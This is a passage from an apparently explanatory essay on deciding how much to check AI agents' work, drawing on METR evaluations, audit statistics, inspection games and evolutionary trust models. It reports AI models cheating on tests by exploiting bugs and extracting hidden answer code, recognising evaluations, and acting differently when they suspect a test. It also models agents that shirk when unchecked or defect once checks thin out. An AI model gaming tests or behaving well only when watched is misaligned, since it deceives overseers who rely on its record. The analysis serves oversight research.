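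Even within one pool, the tasks may not be independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing organisation METR, reports results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. Success on one task was strong evidence that the agent would succeed on that task again, but much weaker evidence that it would succeed on another of similar length. If the engineer's 52 clean tasks were really 13 repetitions each of four kinds of task, they would count as closer to four successes than to 52 when she estimates reliability on a fifth kind. With four successes, the estimated failure rate would be 1/6 instead of 1/54.

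Rare, very large failures are even harder to detect. Suppose that once in 10,000 tasks the agent deletes customer records, at a cost of $2 million. This costs $200 per task on average, so a $30 check that catches 80% of such deletions is well worth running. But the agent has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without deleting any records. The engineer also can't learn from the agent's record how large the loss could be. If she has only considered $2,000 mistakes, she will set L at $2,000 and stop checking after 52 tasks.

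### Random audits

An overseer can avoid the frozen record by checking a random 10% of tasks indefinitely, at an average cost of $3 per task. If the agent fails 5% of the time and her checks catch 80% of failures, she will find one failure per 250 tasks on average. By the time she finds one, she will be about $11,000 worse off than if she had checked everything. Checking half the tasks would reveal the first failure around the 50th task, on average, but would cost $15 per task. If the agent fails only once in 1,000 tasks, nearly all of that money would be wasted.

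Choosing tasks at random also deals with the problem of suspicious-looking changes, because the audited tasks are a fair sample of all the work. Checking every tenth task would usually work as well if the agent behaves the same whether or not a task will be checked, but a fixed interval can coincide with a pattern in the work, such as a monthly run of unusual invoices.

She does not have to audit all tasks at the same rate. Suppose she has 900 routine tasks and 100 risky ones, audits 10% of the routine tasks and all of the risky ones, and finds one failure among the routine tasks and five among the risky ones. Six failures in 190 audits is a rate of 3.2%, but this overstates the agent's failure rate because she audited a larger share of the tasks that were likely to fail. Since she audited one in ten routine tasks, the one failure she found there represents about ten, so the better estimate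 is 15 failures in 1,000 tasks, or 1.5%.

Audits do little about rare disasters. At an audit rate of 10%, collecting 53,000 clean checks takes 530,000 tasks. An engineer in this position would do better to reduce the loss, L. If a backup cuts the loss caused by a deletion from $2 million to $2,000, the number of clean checks she needs drops from about 53,000 to 52. Audits also cannot reveal a type of failure that the reviewer is unable to recognise, because d is zero for that type however many tasks the reviewer checks.

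### One agent, many success rates

An audit estimates the agent's average success rate over the tasks it happens to receive, but this average may poorly predict its success on any particular task. METR's main measure takes into account a task's difficulty, judged by the time a human expert needs to complete it. The measure, called the time horizon, is the task length at which an AI system would succeed with a given probability.

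In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the curve behind these figures. With t for the length of the task, it is equivalent to

success probability = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the probability of success is one half when t equals h. The parameter β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other probability p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

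On METR's figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. A person could correctly describe the model as able to do 12-hour tasks or only one-hour tasks, depending on how often they would accept failure.

With a possible loss of $2,000, the engineer should stop checking only when her confidence exceeds 0.98, far above 80%. The two published horizons imply a β of about 0.59, and extending the curve gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes and a 98% horizon of about one minute. These extrapolations are not reliable measurements. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on broken tasks and choices of method.

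The curve also fits short tasks badly, because models occasionally fail very easy ones. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at everything under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline measure, fell from 12 hours to nine despite the better performance. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. An overseer who breaks a 20-minute task into 5-minute pieces may therefore gain less reliability on each piece than METR's curve suggests. These tests are least accurate for the very high success rates that would justify skipping a check.

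Estimated horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose only 11%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates.

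A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a success. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods, than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

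An engineer makes the same choice, perhaps without noticing, when she builds up an agent's record. If she marks a task as a success whenever the automated tests pass, an agent that has found a way around the tests will have a perfect record. Running the tests again would not help, because the d of that check is close to zero for this kind of failure, so she would have to read the code.

Success rates on test tasks may also be a poor guide to everyday work. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can score, and that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to estimate that AI models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI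 figure includes Naam's correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the correction is too small to explain the gap.

METR has since tried to include some of this messier work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented an updated set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations for one task, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, which a record of successful coding would not have helped predict.

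### Dividing a review budget

If success rates differ so much between tasks, an overseer with limited time has to decide which kinds of work to review. Under the checking rule, if every check costs the same, the overseer should start where (1 − p)dL is largest. Suppose an agent drafts emails with a success rate of 0.75 and a possible loss of $50, calculates invoices at 0.95 with a possible loss of $2,000, and tidies a database at 0.99 with a possible loss of $100,000. If d is 0.8, a check is worth $10 on an email, $80 on an invoice and $800 on the database. The engineer should review the database work first, even though the agent is most reliable at it.

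*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) is an independent researcher's attempt at a general theory of delegation to AI systems. In it, the overseer chooses α (alpha), the share of each class of task that they let the AI system handle under the available supervision. α ranges from 0 to 1 and can change over time. Azevedo treats the share of outputs that someone reviews as a separate resource.

Azevedo looks for the values of α that minimise the total burden of oversight while still delivering enough successful work. Writing p for the agent's success rate before any correction, the burden for one class of task is

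α²/√(p(1 − p))

The square means that the burden rises faster and faster as the overseer delegates more of the same class. The other factor comes from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown rate. The constraint is that the average of αp over all classes must reach a target. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, gives

α = (λ/2) × p√(p(1 − p))

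where λ is just large enough to meet the target. A separate ceiling on α, which rises with the agent's demonstrated competence, can reduce the result. Without the ceiling, α is greatest at a success rate of 0.75.

Suppose three equally large classes of task have success rates of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, and the target is 0.5. If the ceiling does not apply, an overseer following the formula delegates 66% of the first class, 86% of the second and 55% of the third. The overseer would therefore delegate more of the work that the agent gets wrong half the time than of the work it nearly always gets right.

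Azevedo says α is low at high success rates because review rarely finds errors there. That would be a good reason to review a reliable agent less, but α is the share of work delegated, and it is hard to see why reliability should reduce that share. The result comes from the Fisher term, which makes delegation more burdensome as the success rate approaches 1. Azevedo defends the squared α at some length as a model of rising burden, but gives much less reason to think that the burden of supervising an agent follows the Fisher term.

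The basic formula also leaves out the possible loss, so two classes with the same success rate get the same α even if a failure means a misspelt email in one and a deleted database in the other. The constraint doesn't include repairs either. Since α cannot exceed 1, the target can never be higher than the agent's average uncorrected success rate (0.73 in the example), however good the reviewers are.

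A simpler result in the same paper is more useful. If reviewers look at a share s of the outputs and repair a fraction d of the failures they see, the delivered success rate is p + (1 − p)ds. To reach a target q, they must review at least

s = (q − p)/((1 − p)d)

In Azevedo's example, the agent succeeds 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of failures, and the target success rate is 80%. Reviewing every output would raise the success rate by 29.25 percentage points, to about 84%. Reaching the target requires a gain of 25 points, so reviewers must check 25/29.25, or about 85%, of the outputs. A target of 90% would require a better agent or better reviewers. An overseer can do this calculation before delegating.

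The paper also describes how good reviewing can make an agent look more reliable than it is, a problem Azevedo calls masking. If an agent succeeds two thirds of the time and reviewers repair 70% of its failures, 90% of the delivered work is correct. An overseer who logs only the delivered work will credit the agent with 90%, and if she then withdraws the reviewers, the success rate will fall to 67%. To avoid this, she has to record what the agent produced before anyone corrected it, at least for a sample of tasks. Random audits provide such a sample if she records the result before making the repair.

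In Azevedo's model, old evidence loses weight over time, unlike in the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2). New observations move the estimate towards the agent's true success rate, while the passage of time moves it back towards a starting value. If checking stops, a cautious starting value would eventually prompt the overseer to check again. This solves the problem of the frozen record, but the estimate stays biased even under constant observation. With ten units of observation to two of decay and a starting value of zero, an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 gets an estimate of 0.67. Azevedo uses this estimate to show that masking makes the system look 35% more competent than it is. Measured against the true rate of 0.8, the overstatement is only about 18%.

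Azevedo calculates how long a system can run before a person must intervene by dividing its safety margin by the speed at which its performance declines. The margin is the best quality the system can deliver, minus the quality required and an allowance for the complexity of the workflow. In a partly reconstructed software project with 2,400 items, the margin was about 0.064 and performance fell by about 0.012 per period, so the system could run for 5.3 periods.

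The evidence for this comes from simulations that Azevedo built on the theory's assumptions, and from that one reconstructed project. In the simulations, sending work to the right reviewer and prioritizing the most uncertain items raised the success rate from 0.545 to 0.579. The formula for how long a system can run overestimated the simulated times by about 20%. Azevedo describes these tests as internal checks, and did not compare the method with strong alternatives. In the model, every outcome is either right or wrong, reviewers always catch the same fraction of failures, and the agents never adapt to the people reviewing them.

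## Monitoring an agent that reacts to being watched

The checking rule treats the agent's failure rate as fixed. But suppose the engineer hires a human contractor to rewrite the invoice code. He may test his work carefully when he expects her to read it and skip the tests when he does not. His failure rate then depends on how much she checks, which in turn should depend on his failure rate. Economists call this a principal-agent problem.

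### Hidden action

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes do what suits him instead of what suits the principal. Jensen and Meckling divide the costs of this conflict into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring. The agent spends money on "bonding", which means guaranteeing that he will behave well or that she will be compensated if he does not. The principal also bears a "residual loss", because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would be best for her. If the engineer spends $60 on reading the code, the contractor pays $20 to insure her against faults, and the finished code is worth $30 less to her than it could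 have been, the agency costs are $110.

Monitoring is broader here than in Loi and colleagues' model, since it also covers budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. A rule that keeps the contractor out of the live payment system therefore counts as monitoring. Eliminating the residual loss is rarely worth the expense. The engineer should stop adding safeguards once another dollar spent on them would reduce the loss by less than a dollar.

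The conflict is hard to settle by contract because the contractor's effort is hidden. The engineer can see whether the invoices come out right, but that depends on luck as well as care. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) examines how best to pay someone in this position. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could observe his effort, she would pay him a fixed wage of 0.25 and require an effort of 1, in the units of the example. But she sees only how long the machine runs. A fixed wage would give him no reason to work, so she has to pay him more when the machine runs longer. His income then depends partly on luck, and because he dislikes that risk, he is expensive to motivate. Under the best contract she can offer, his effort is only 0.5.

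Holmström's main result is that any evidence about the agent's effort, however unreliable, can make both parties better off if it adds to what the outcome already reveals. They can use it to make his pay depend more on effort and less on luck. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of insurance against burglary. If good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes, a break-in is evidence about the locks, and the size of the loss adds no further evidence about them. The policyholder should therefore pay a fixed amount towards any loss, and the insurer the rest.

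The result does not subtract the cost of collecting evidence from its value, so an unreliable inspection may still cost more than it is worth. Holmström's original proof also assumes that a level of effort is the agent's best choice if no small change would improve on it. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) extends the result to cases where this assumption fails.

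In Holmström's model, the owner can work out in advance how hard the repairman will work under the contract she offers. She learns nothing new about his effort from a breakdown, but she still has to pay him less after one, because otherwise he would have no reason to work. Monitoring therefore has a purpose here that it lacks in the checking rule, because the prospect of a check can change what the agent does even if the overseer learns nothing from it.

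### The inspection game

The simplest model of this effect is the inspection game. The contractor can work properly or shirk, the engineer can inspect or not, and neither knows what the other has chosen. Shirking saves him effort worth e, but if she catches him he loses F, perhaps in the form of future contracts. An inspection costs her k, always detects shirking, and prevents a loss of L when it does.

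| | She inspects | She does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| He works | He gets 0, she gets −k | He gets 0, she gets 0 |
| He shirks | He gets e − F, she gets −k | He gets e, she gets −L |

Suppose e is less than F and k is less than L. If she always inspects, he will work. But if he always works, she has no reason to inspect, and if she never inspects, he will shirk, which gives her a reason to inspect again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans in which neither could do better by changing only their own, is for both to choose at random.

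Let i be the probability that she inspects. Shirking gives him e − iF on average, and working gives him 0. He would always shirk if the first number were positive and never if it were negative, so he is willing to do either only when

i = e/F

Let s be the probability that he shirks. Inspecting costs her k, and not inspecting costs her sL on average. She is willing to do either only when

s = k/L

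With e = $10, F = $100, k = $5 and L = $500, she inspects 10% of tasks and he shirks on 1% of them. The game costs her an average of $5 per task, of which 50 cents is for inspections and $4.50 comes from the 0.9% of tasks on which he shirks and she does not inspect.

A shirking rate of 1% is the failure rate at which a perfectly accurate check breaks even under the checking rule. If the failure rate were fixed, she could compare it with this threshold and decide whether to check, but the contractor reacts to her decisions in ways that keep bringing the rate back to the threshold.

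| | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 1% |
| The penalty doubles to $200 | 5% | 1% |
| The gain from shirking triples to $30 | 30% | 1% |
| An inspection costs only 50 cents | 10% | 0.1% |
| The possible loss doubles to $1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |

The engineer's inspection rate depends only on what the contractor stands to gain or lose by shirking, and his shirking rate depends only on her costs. If one contractor saves $10 by shirking and another saves $30, she inspects the second three times as often, even though she knows that both shirk on 1% of tasks. Someone watching her might wrongly conclude that she thinks the second contractor is less reliable.

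Her opinion of contractors in general affects how often she inspects only if she thinks that fewer than one in 100 would shirk given the chance. She then stops inspecting altogether, and those few shirk every time. Otherwise, her inspection rate stays the same. Suppose she believes that half of the contractors would never shirk, but she cannot tell which. In equilibrium the other half shirk on 2% of their tasks, so the overall rate is still 1%, and she still inspects 10% of tasks.

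If her inspections detect and repair only 80% of shirking, both rates rise by a quarter, to 12.5% and 1.25%. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from shirking, no amount of inspection will deter him, though she can still catch and repair his bad work.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, coined the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent as part of nature. The name refers to Crusoe acting as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't take the chance of meeting the police as given, because the police patrol more when people speed. Tsebelis argued that a higher fine therefore reduces patrols but not speeding in the long run. Drivers may slow down at first, but the police then have less reason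 to enforce the limit, and speeding returns to its earlier rate. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect.

Tsebelis notes that drivers and police can reach the same equilibrium without calculating probabilities, by comparing how well their options have worked and switching to the better one. But the conclusion does depend on other details of the model. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory to argue that the paradox disappears when the number of players is finite.

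### Committing to a rate

The engineer can do much better if she announces an inspection rate and keeps to it. At a rate of 11%, shirking saves the contractor $10 but costs him an average of $11 in penalties, so he always works. The inspections cost her 55 cents per task, compared with a total of $5 when she could not commit. A larger penalty now helps her. If it doubled to $200, she could announce a rate of 5.5% and pay about 28 cents per task.

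Once the contractor always works, every inspection wastes $5, so she will be tempted to skip it. If he expects her to skip it, he will shirk. She therefore needs a way to commit to inspecting, such as a program that picks tasks at random and sends them to an outside reviewer she has already paid. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, uses the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it.

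The engineer must also choose unpredictably which tasks to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods, while the other party can see when she has used one. Suppose the engineer can inspect only one of the contractor's next two tasks, and will end the contract if she catches him shirking. If she inspects the first task with probability i, shirking on it gives him 10 − 100i on average. If he waits, he can safely shirk on the second task only if she has already used her inspection, so waiting gives him 10i on average. These are equal when i is 1/11, so she should inspect the first task with that probability and otherwise save her inspection for the second.

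Von Stengel shows that if she commits to this plan, the contractor will work for as long as she has an inspection left. The plan is the same whether he intends to shirk once or many times, and she does not need to know whether he has already shirked undetected. This matters in von Stengel's example, the theft of nuclear material in several small amounts, because an inspector may not learn of a theft that happened on a day she did not inspect.

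Committing has a disadvantage if an inspection can repair harm as well as deter it. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, compare an enforcer who commits first with one who waits and adjusts her enforcement to the amount of wrongdoing. The value of commitment therefore depends on the case. It is large with the contractor, where commitment saves the engineer about $4.45 per task.

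### Asking an agent to choose

An overseer may also ask an agent to choose between options that the agent understands better than she does. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models an agent who can see the value of every option, has his own preferences among them, and may lie about their value. The overseer first commits to a policy that specifies what she will inspect and accept after each possible message from the agent. The agent then looks at the options and sends the message that serves him best. Finally, the overseer carries out her policy, and each inspection reduces her net gain.

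Suppose there are 100 possible fixes for a fault in the invoice code. Each has a 1% chance of working, a working fix is worth $1,000, and testing one costs $30. A fix chosen at random is worth only $10 on average, which is less than the cost of the test, so the engineer would do better to install one untested. If she asked the agent for a fix and accepted it without testing, he would propose his own favourite, which would also be worth only $10 on average. But she can announce that she will test the one fix he proposes and accept it only if it works. He then gains nothing from proposing a fix that fails, so she pays for a test only when at least one of the 100 works, which has a probability of about 63.4%. This policy is worth 0.634 × $970, or about $615. The agent may still choose whichever working fix he likes best, but she loses nothing because every working fix is worth the same to her.

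Asking for a proposal and inspecting it does not always work this well. If inspections are very expensive, the overseer should choose the option with the highest average value without inspecting anything. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when consulting the agent is free, the better of these two policies always gives her at least a third of the value she would get from the best possible policy.

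For the last step of the proof, let A be the highest average value of any single option, and B the average value of the best option after subtracting the inspection cost. No policy can earn more than A + B. Choosing without inspection earns A, and inspecting a proposal earns at least B/2 if the overseer sets the right standard for accepting it. If M is the larger of these two amounts, then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so no policy can earn more than 3M.

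Finding the best policy itself is much harder. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It remains NP-hard even if consulting the agent costs so much that the overseer does all the searching herself, because she still has to decide which options to open, in what order, and when to take one unseen. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave open what to do when the cost of consulting the agent is moderate, and how much an overseer could gain from inspecting at random.

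### Paying the company behind a model

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the supervised agent is the company that runs an AI model, not the model itself. A customer pays for text or code but cannot see which model produced it, so the company can save money by using a cheaper one. The customer first commits to a contract that sets the payments and which results of a cheap first evaluation lead to an expensive second one. The company then chooses a model. The customer sees the first result, pays for the second evaluation if the contract requires it, and pays the company according to the contract.

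Even a good contract can leave the customer with nothing. Suppose an answer from the better model is worth $2 to the customer and costs the company $1 to produce, while an answer from the worse model is worthless and costs nothing. If the customer can tell the two answers apart only by paying $1 for an evaluation, the evaluation and the company's production cost add up to the full $2 that the better answer is worth.

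Random inspection seems to solve this problem at a cost that can always be reduced further. The customer could inspect one answer in ten and pay $10 each time the inspection revealed the better model. The company would still receive an average of $1 per answer, but inspections would cost the customer an average of 10 cents per answer. Inspecting one in 1,000 and paying $1,000 would reduce that to a tenth of a cent. The customer can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more each time, so no contract is the best one. The same is true of the engineer who commits to an inspection rate, since a penalty of $1 million would let her inspect almost nothing.

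Saig and colleagues point out that nobody uses such contracts, because the payments would exceed any real budget and deter even a slightly risk-averse company. They show that a best contract exists if the customer cannot commit to inspection probabilities, or if an inspection can only reduce the payment. The first condition resembles the original inspection game, in which the overseer inspects at random only when she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

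The best contract without random inspection is easy to compute if the company has only a few models to choose from, or if the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a contract guaranteed to achieve any fixed fraction of the best contract's value.

Saig and colleagues also calculated contracts from existing test data. For 805 general questions, the first evaluation checked whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the second compared it with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer would inspect only the short answers, pay $0.47 for those that won the comparison, and pay $0.03 for long ones without inspecting them. The customer would earn $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that did not adapt. This result depends on assuming that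 a winning answer is worth $2, and no real company responded to the contract. For a set of coding tasks, the customer should inspect code that passes every initial test when inspection is cheap, code that fails every test when inspection costs more, and nothing when it costs more still.

### Control that backfires

All these models assume that monitoring does not change what the agent wants. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this assumption with people. Each agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum amount or leave him free. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so the principal should always set a minimum.

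Many agents did the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. When the principal could require a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if she left them free but only about 12 if she imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. Principals gained from control only at the highest minimum, 20 points, which was enough to outweigh the agents' reaction. Most of the principals who could require 5 or 10 points chose not to, and earned more as a result. Many of the agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust or a restriction of their freedom.

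Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times. Some agents again gave less under control, but the reductions were mostly small, and principals who imposed a minimum tended to earn more than those who did not. People do sometimes respond badly to control, but an overseer should not assume that leaving them alone will produce better results.

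A random inspection differs from a minimum contribution, but a similar reaction to it would change the inspection game. Suppose the contractor resents being inspected, and each percentage point on the announced inspection rate makes shirking worth 50 cents more to him. His gain from shirking is then 10 + 50i instead of 10, and the rate needed to deter him doubles from 10% to 20%. If each point added more than a dollar, raising the rate would make shirking more attractive.

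### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

When the engineer replaces the contractor with a coding agent, the penalty is no longer obvious. A deployed model does not pay fines or lose future income. The engineer can stop using it or restrict what it can do, but this deters the model only if the prospect of it affects how the model acts. If it does not, F is effectively zero. Inspections then let her fix bad work but not prevent it, so the checking rule is the better guide.

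Developers can penalise a model during training by adjusting it after bad results. This is closer to the process Tsebelis describes than to a fine, because behaviour that has worked better becomes more common without anyone calculating which behaviour is best. The adjustment responds only to what the developer's checks detect, so training can make a shortcut more common if it passes them.

The gain from shirking is just as unclear. A model does not get tired or bored, and Holmström noted that the conflict disappears if the agent doesn't mind effort up to the level the principal wants. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in its tests, so a model can take shortcuts without saving itself any effort in the human sense. For such a model, e would have to represent how strongly its training favours the shortcut, and nobody can measure that in dollars or compare it with a penalty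 to calculate an inspection rate.

It also matters whose interests the agent's behaviour serves. The company that runs a model has a financial incentive to save on computing, which a customer can change by withholding payment. The model's behaviour may instead reflect what its trainers rewarded, including approval from users. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a firm as a person with motives, because its behaviour results from contracts between many people. The same caution applies to an AI service. A penalty for the company may lead it to choose or train a better model, but it gives the model already working on the engineer's code no reason to be more careful.

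Falk and Kosfeld's results are even harder to apply to AI models, because their explanation depends on how people feel about being controlled. An overseer would need separate evidence that a model does worse work when she restricts it.

The assumption with the most direct evidence is that an agent may behave differently when it expects a check. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked them to tell which was which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. These models were from early 2025, and later ones may well be better.

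A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and they found that this belief made covert actions less likely. The improvement may therefore be smaller when the model thinks its work is real.

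Suppose a coding agent with this ability responds to incentives as the contractor does, with e = $10 and F = $100, and the engineer commits to checking 20% of tasks, twice the rate that would deter an agent without it. The agent suspects a check on 80% of the tasks she checks and on 10% of the others. When it suspects nothing, the chance of a check is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.72), or about 5%, which is too low to deter it, so it shirks on all of these tasks, which make up 76% of the total. The engineer finds shirking in 20% of the tasks she checks, but the agent shirks on 90% of the tasks she doesn't check. To deter it, she would have to check a third of all tasks instead of a tenth.

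An overseer can prevent an agent from telling which real tasks will be checked by choosing them at random after the agent has finished. This works for invoice code, which she can read before it goes live. It does not work when the agent's action causes harm immediately, as deleting customer records does. She then has to rely on tests with artificial records, which the agent may be able to recognise.

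## Trust built up over repeated dealings

In the inspection game, the engineer treats every task as her first with the contractor. If she hires him every week, she can check all his work at first and less of it once he has a good record. Researchers have used three related models to study whether people who do this fare better than people who always or never check, and how their partners respond.

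All three use evolutionary game theory. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) traces the field to an attempt, more than 50 years ago, to explain why fighting animals limit their aggression. In these models, each player follows a fixed rule, called a strategy, instead of working out the best reply to the others. Players copy others who earn more, so successful strategies spread. Occasionally, a player switches to another strategy at random.

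In the simplest version, a player picks another at random and copies their strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βx))

where x is how much more the other player earns and β is how strongly earnings influence the choice. With β = 0.1 and a difference of one point, the probability is about 52.5%, compared with 50% when both earn the same. Each step is close to a coin toss, but the small bias adds up over thousands of steps. The random switches are so rare that the whole population has usually settled on one strategy before the next switch happens. A "common" strategy is therefore one that everybody uses for much of the time.

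### Checking until a partner has earned trust

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) applies this method to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

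One example is an online shop's automated sales agent. It cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by pushing expensive ones. The customer cooperates by continuing to use it and defects by asking for a human instead. The example fits the model only loosely, because under the model's payoffs a customer gains by abandoning an agent that gives good advice.

A well-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Most models assume that learning this move doesn't reduce a player's payoff. Han and colleagues subtract ε (epsilon) from the payoff for finding it out, since a customer, for example, needs time to establish whether a recommendation was honest. A tit-for-tat player loses ε in every round.

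They then add a strategy that can be called the threshold truster. It starts by playing tit-for-tat and counts the partner's cooperative moves minus the defections. Once the count reaches a threshold, θ (theta), it cooperates by default and checks the partner's move in each round only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, the strategy goes back to tit-for-tat. In these models, p is a checking rate, not the overseer's confidence. Trust here is a rule for changing the amount of monitoring as the record grows, whereas Loi and colleagues' measure uses one planned amount of monitoring for one task.

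By default, a game lasts 50 rounds, ε is 0.25, θ is 3 and p is 0.25. Against a partner who always cooperates, a threshold truster checks the first 3 rounds and a quarter of the other 47, which makes 14.75 checks on average, or about 30% of the 50 that tit-for-tat makes. Checking lowers the truster's score by 3.7 points, compared with 12.5 for tit-for-tat, so the truster finishes with 46.3 points and tit-for-tat with 37.5.

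With these defaults, the threshold truster is the most common strategy as long as a check deducts no more than about 0.3 points. When checks are free, it ties with tit-for-tat, because skipping them saves nothing. When checks deduct a lot, unconditional defectors become the most common. Even when a check deducts almost as much as cooperating does (1 point), Han and colleagues find more cooperation in populations that can use trust-based strategies than in those that cannot.

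### Defectors who wait

A partner can exploit this rule by behaving well until the checks become rare. Han and colleagues include such a strategy, which cooperates until it reaches the same threshold θ and defects from then on. Against this "waiting defector", a threshold truster loses a point each round until a check reveals the defection, which takes four rounds on average.

| Strategy | Points in 50 rounds with a steady cooperator | Points in 50 rounds with a waiting defector |
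|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | −44 |
| Tit-for-tat | 37.5 | −10.5 |
| Threshold truster | 46.3 | −12.5 |

The truster scores 8.8 points more than tit-for-tat with a cooperator and 2 points less with a waiting defector, so it does better unless more than about four in five of its partners are waiting defectors.

Here too, a defector that waits does worse than the trusters. It earns about 10 points from a truster, while two trusters earn 46 each from one another. But if trusters check only 4% of rounds, the defector goes unnoticed for about 21 rounds and earns 45 points, compared with 49 for the trusters. Below about 3.5%, or one check in 29 rounds, a lone waiting defector earns more than the trusters around it, and others start to copy it.

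An intermediate rate of checking therefore does best whenever checks reduce the checker's payoff. A truster who checks too often loses nearly as much payoff to checking as a tit-for-tat player, while checking too rarely encourages defectors who wait until they are trusted. In Han and colleagues' simulations, when checks reduced payoffs only slightly but were very infrequent, there was less cooperation than when no trust-based strategy was available, because tit-for-tat players would have caught the defectors at once.

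Defecting is easier in this model than in real life because the defector knows exactly when the truster will start checking less often. A real defector would have to find out or guess. Han and colleagues conclude that trusters should keep their threshold secret. If an engineer tells her contractor that she reads everything for three weeks and then one task in four, he knows when bad work is less likely to be caught.

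Han and colleagues also ask whether people would trust a chatbot with a multimillion-dollar transaction. They vary the importance of the game by multiplying all its payoffs while keeping the cost of a check the same. At a tenth of the normal importance, mutual cooperation is worth 0.1 points per round and a check costs 0.25, so defection prevails. At 1,000 times the normal importance, the cost of a check is negligible by comparison, but in games of 20 rounds threshold trusters almost disappear and waiting defectors become by far the most common.

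Han and colleagues explain that when so few rounds remain, trusters cannot make up what they lose just after the threshold. In a population of 100 trusters and waiting defectors, the trusters earn more than the defectors only if there are at least 32 trusters. In games of 50 rounds, 11 trusters are enough. Trust-based strategies therefore survive at much higher levels of importance when the relationship is long.

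### The drift towards not checking

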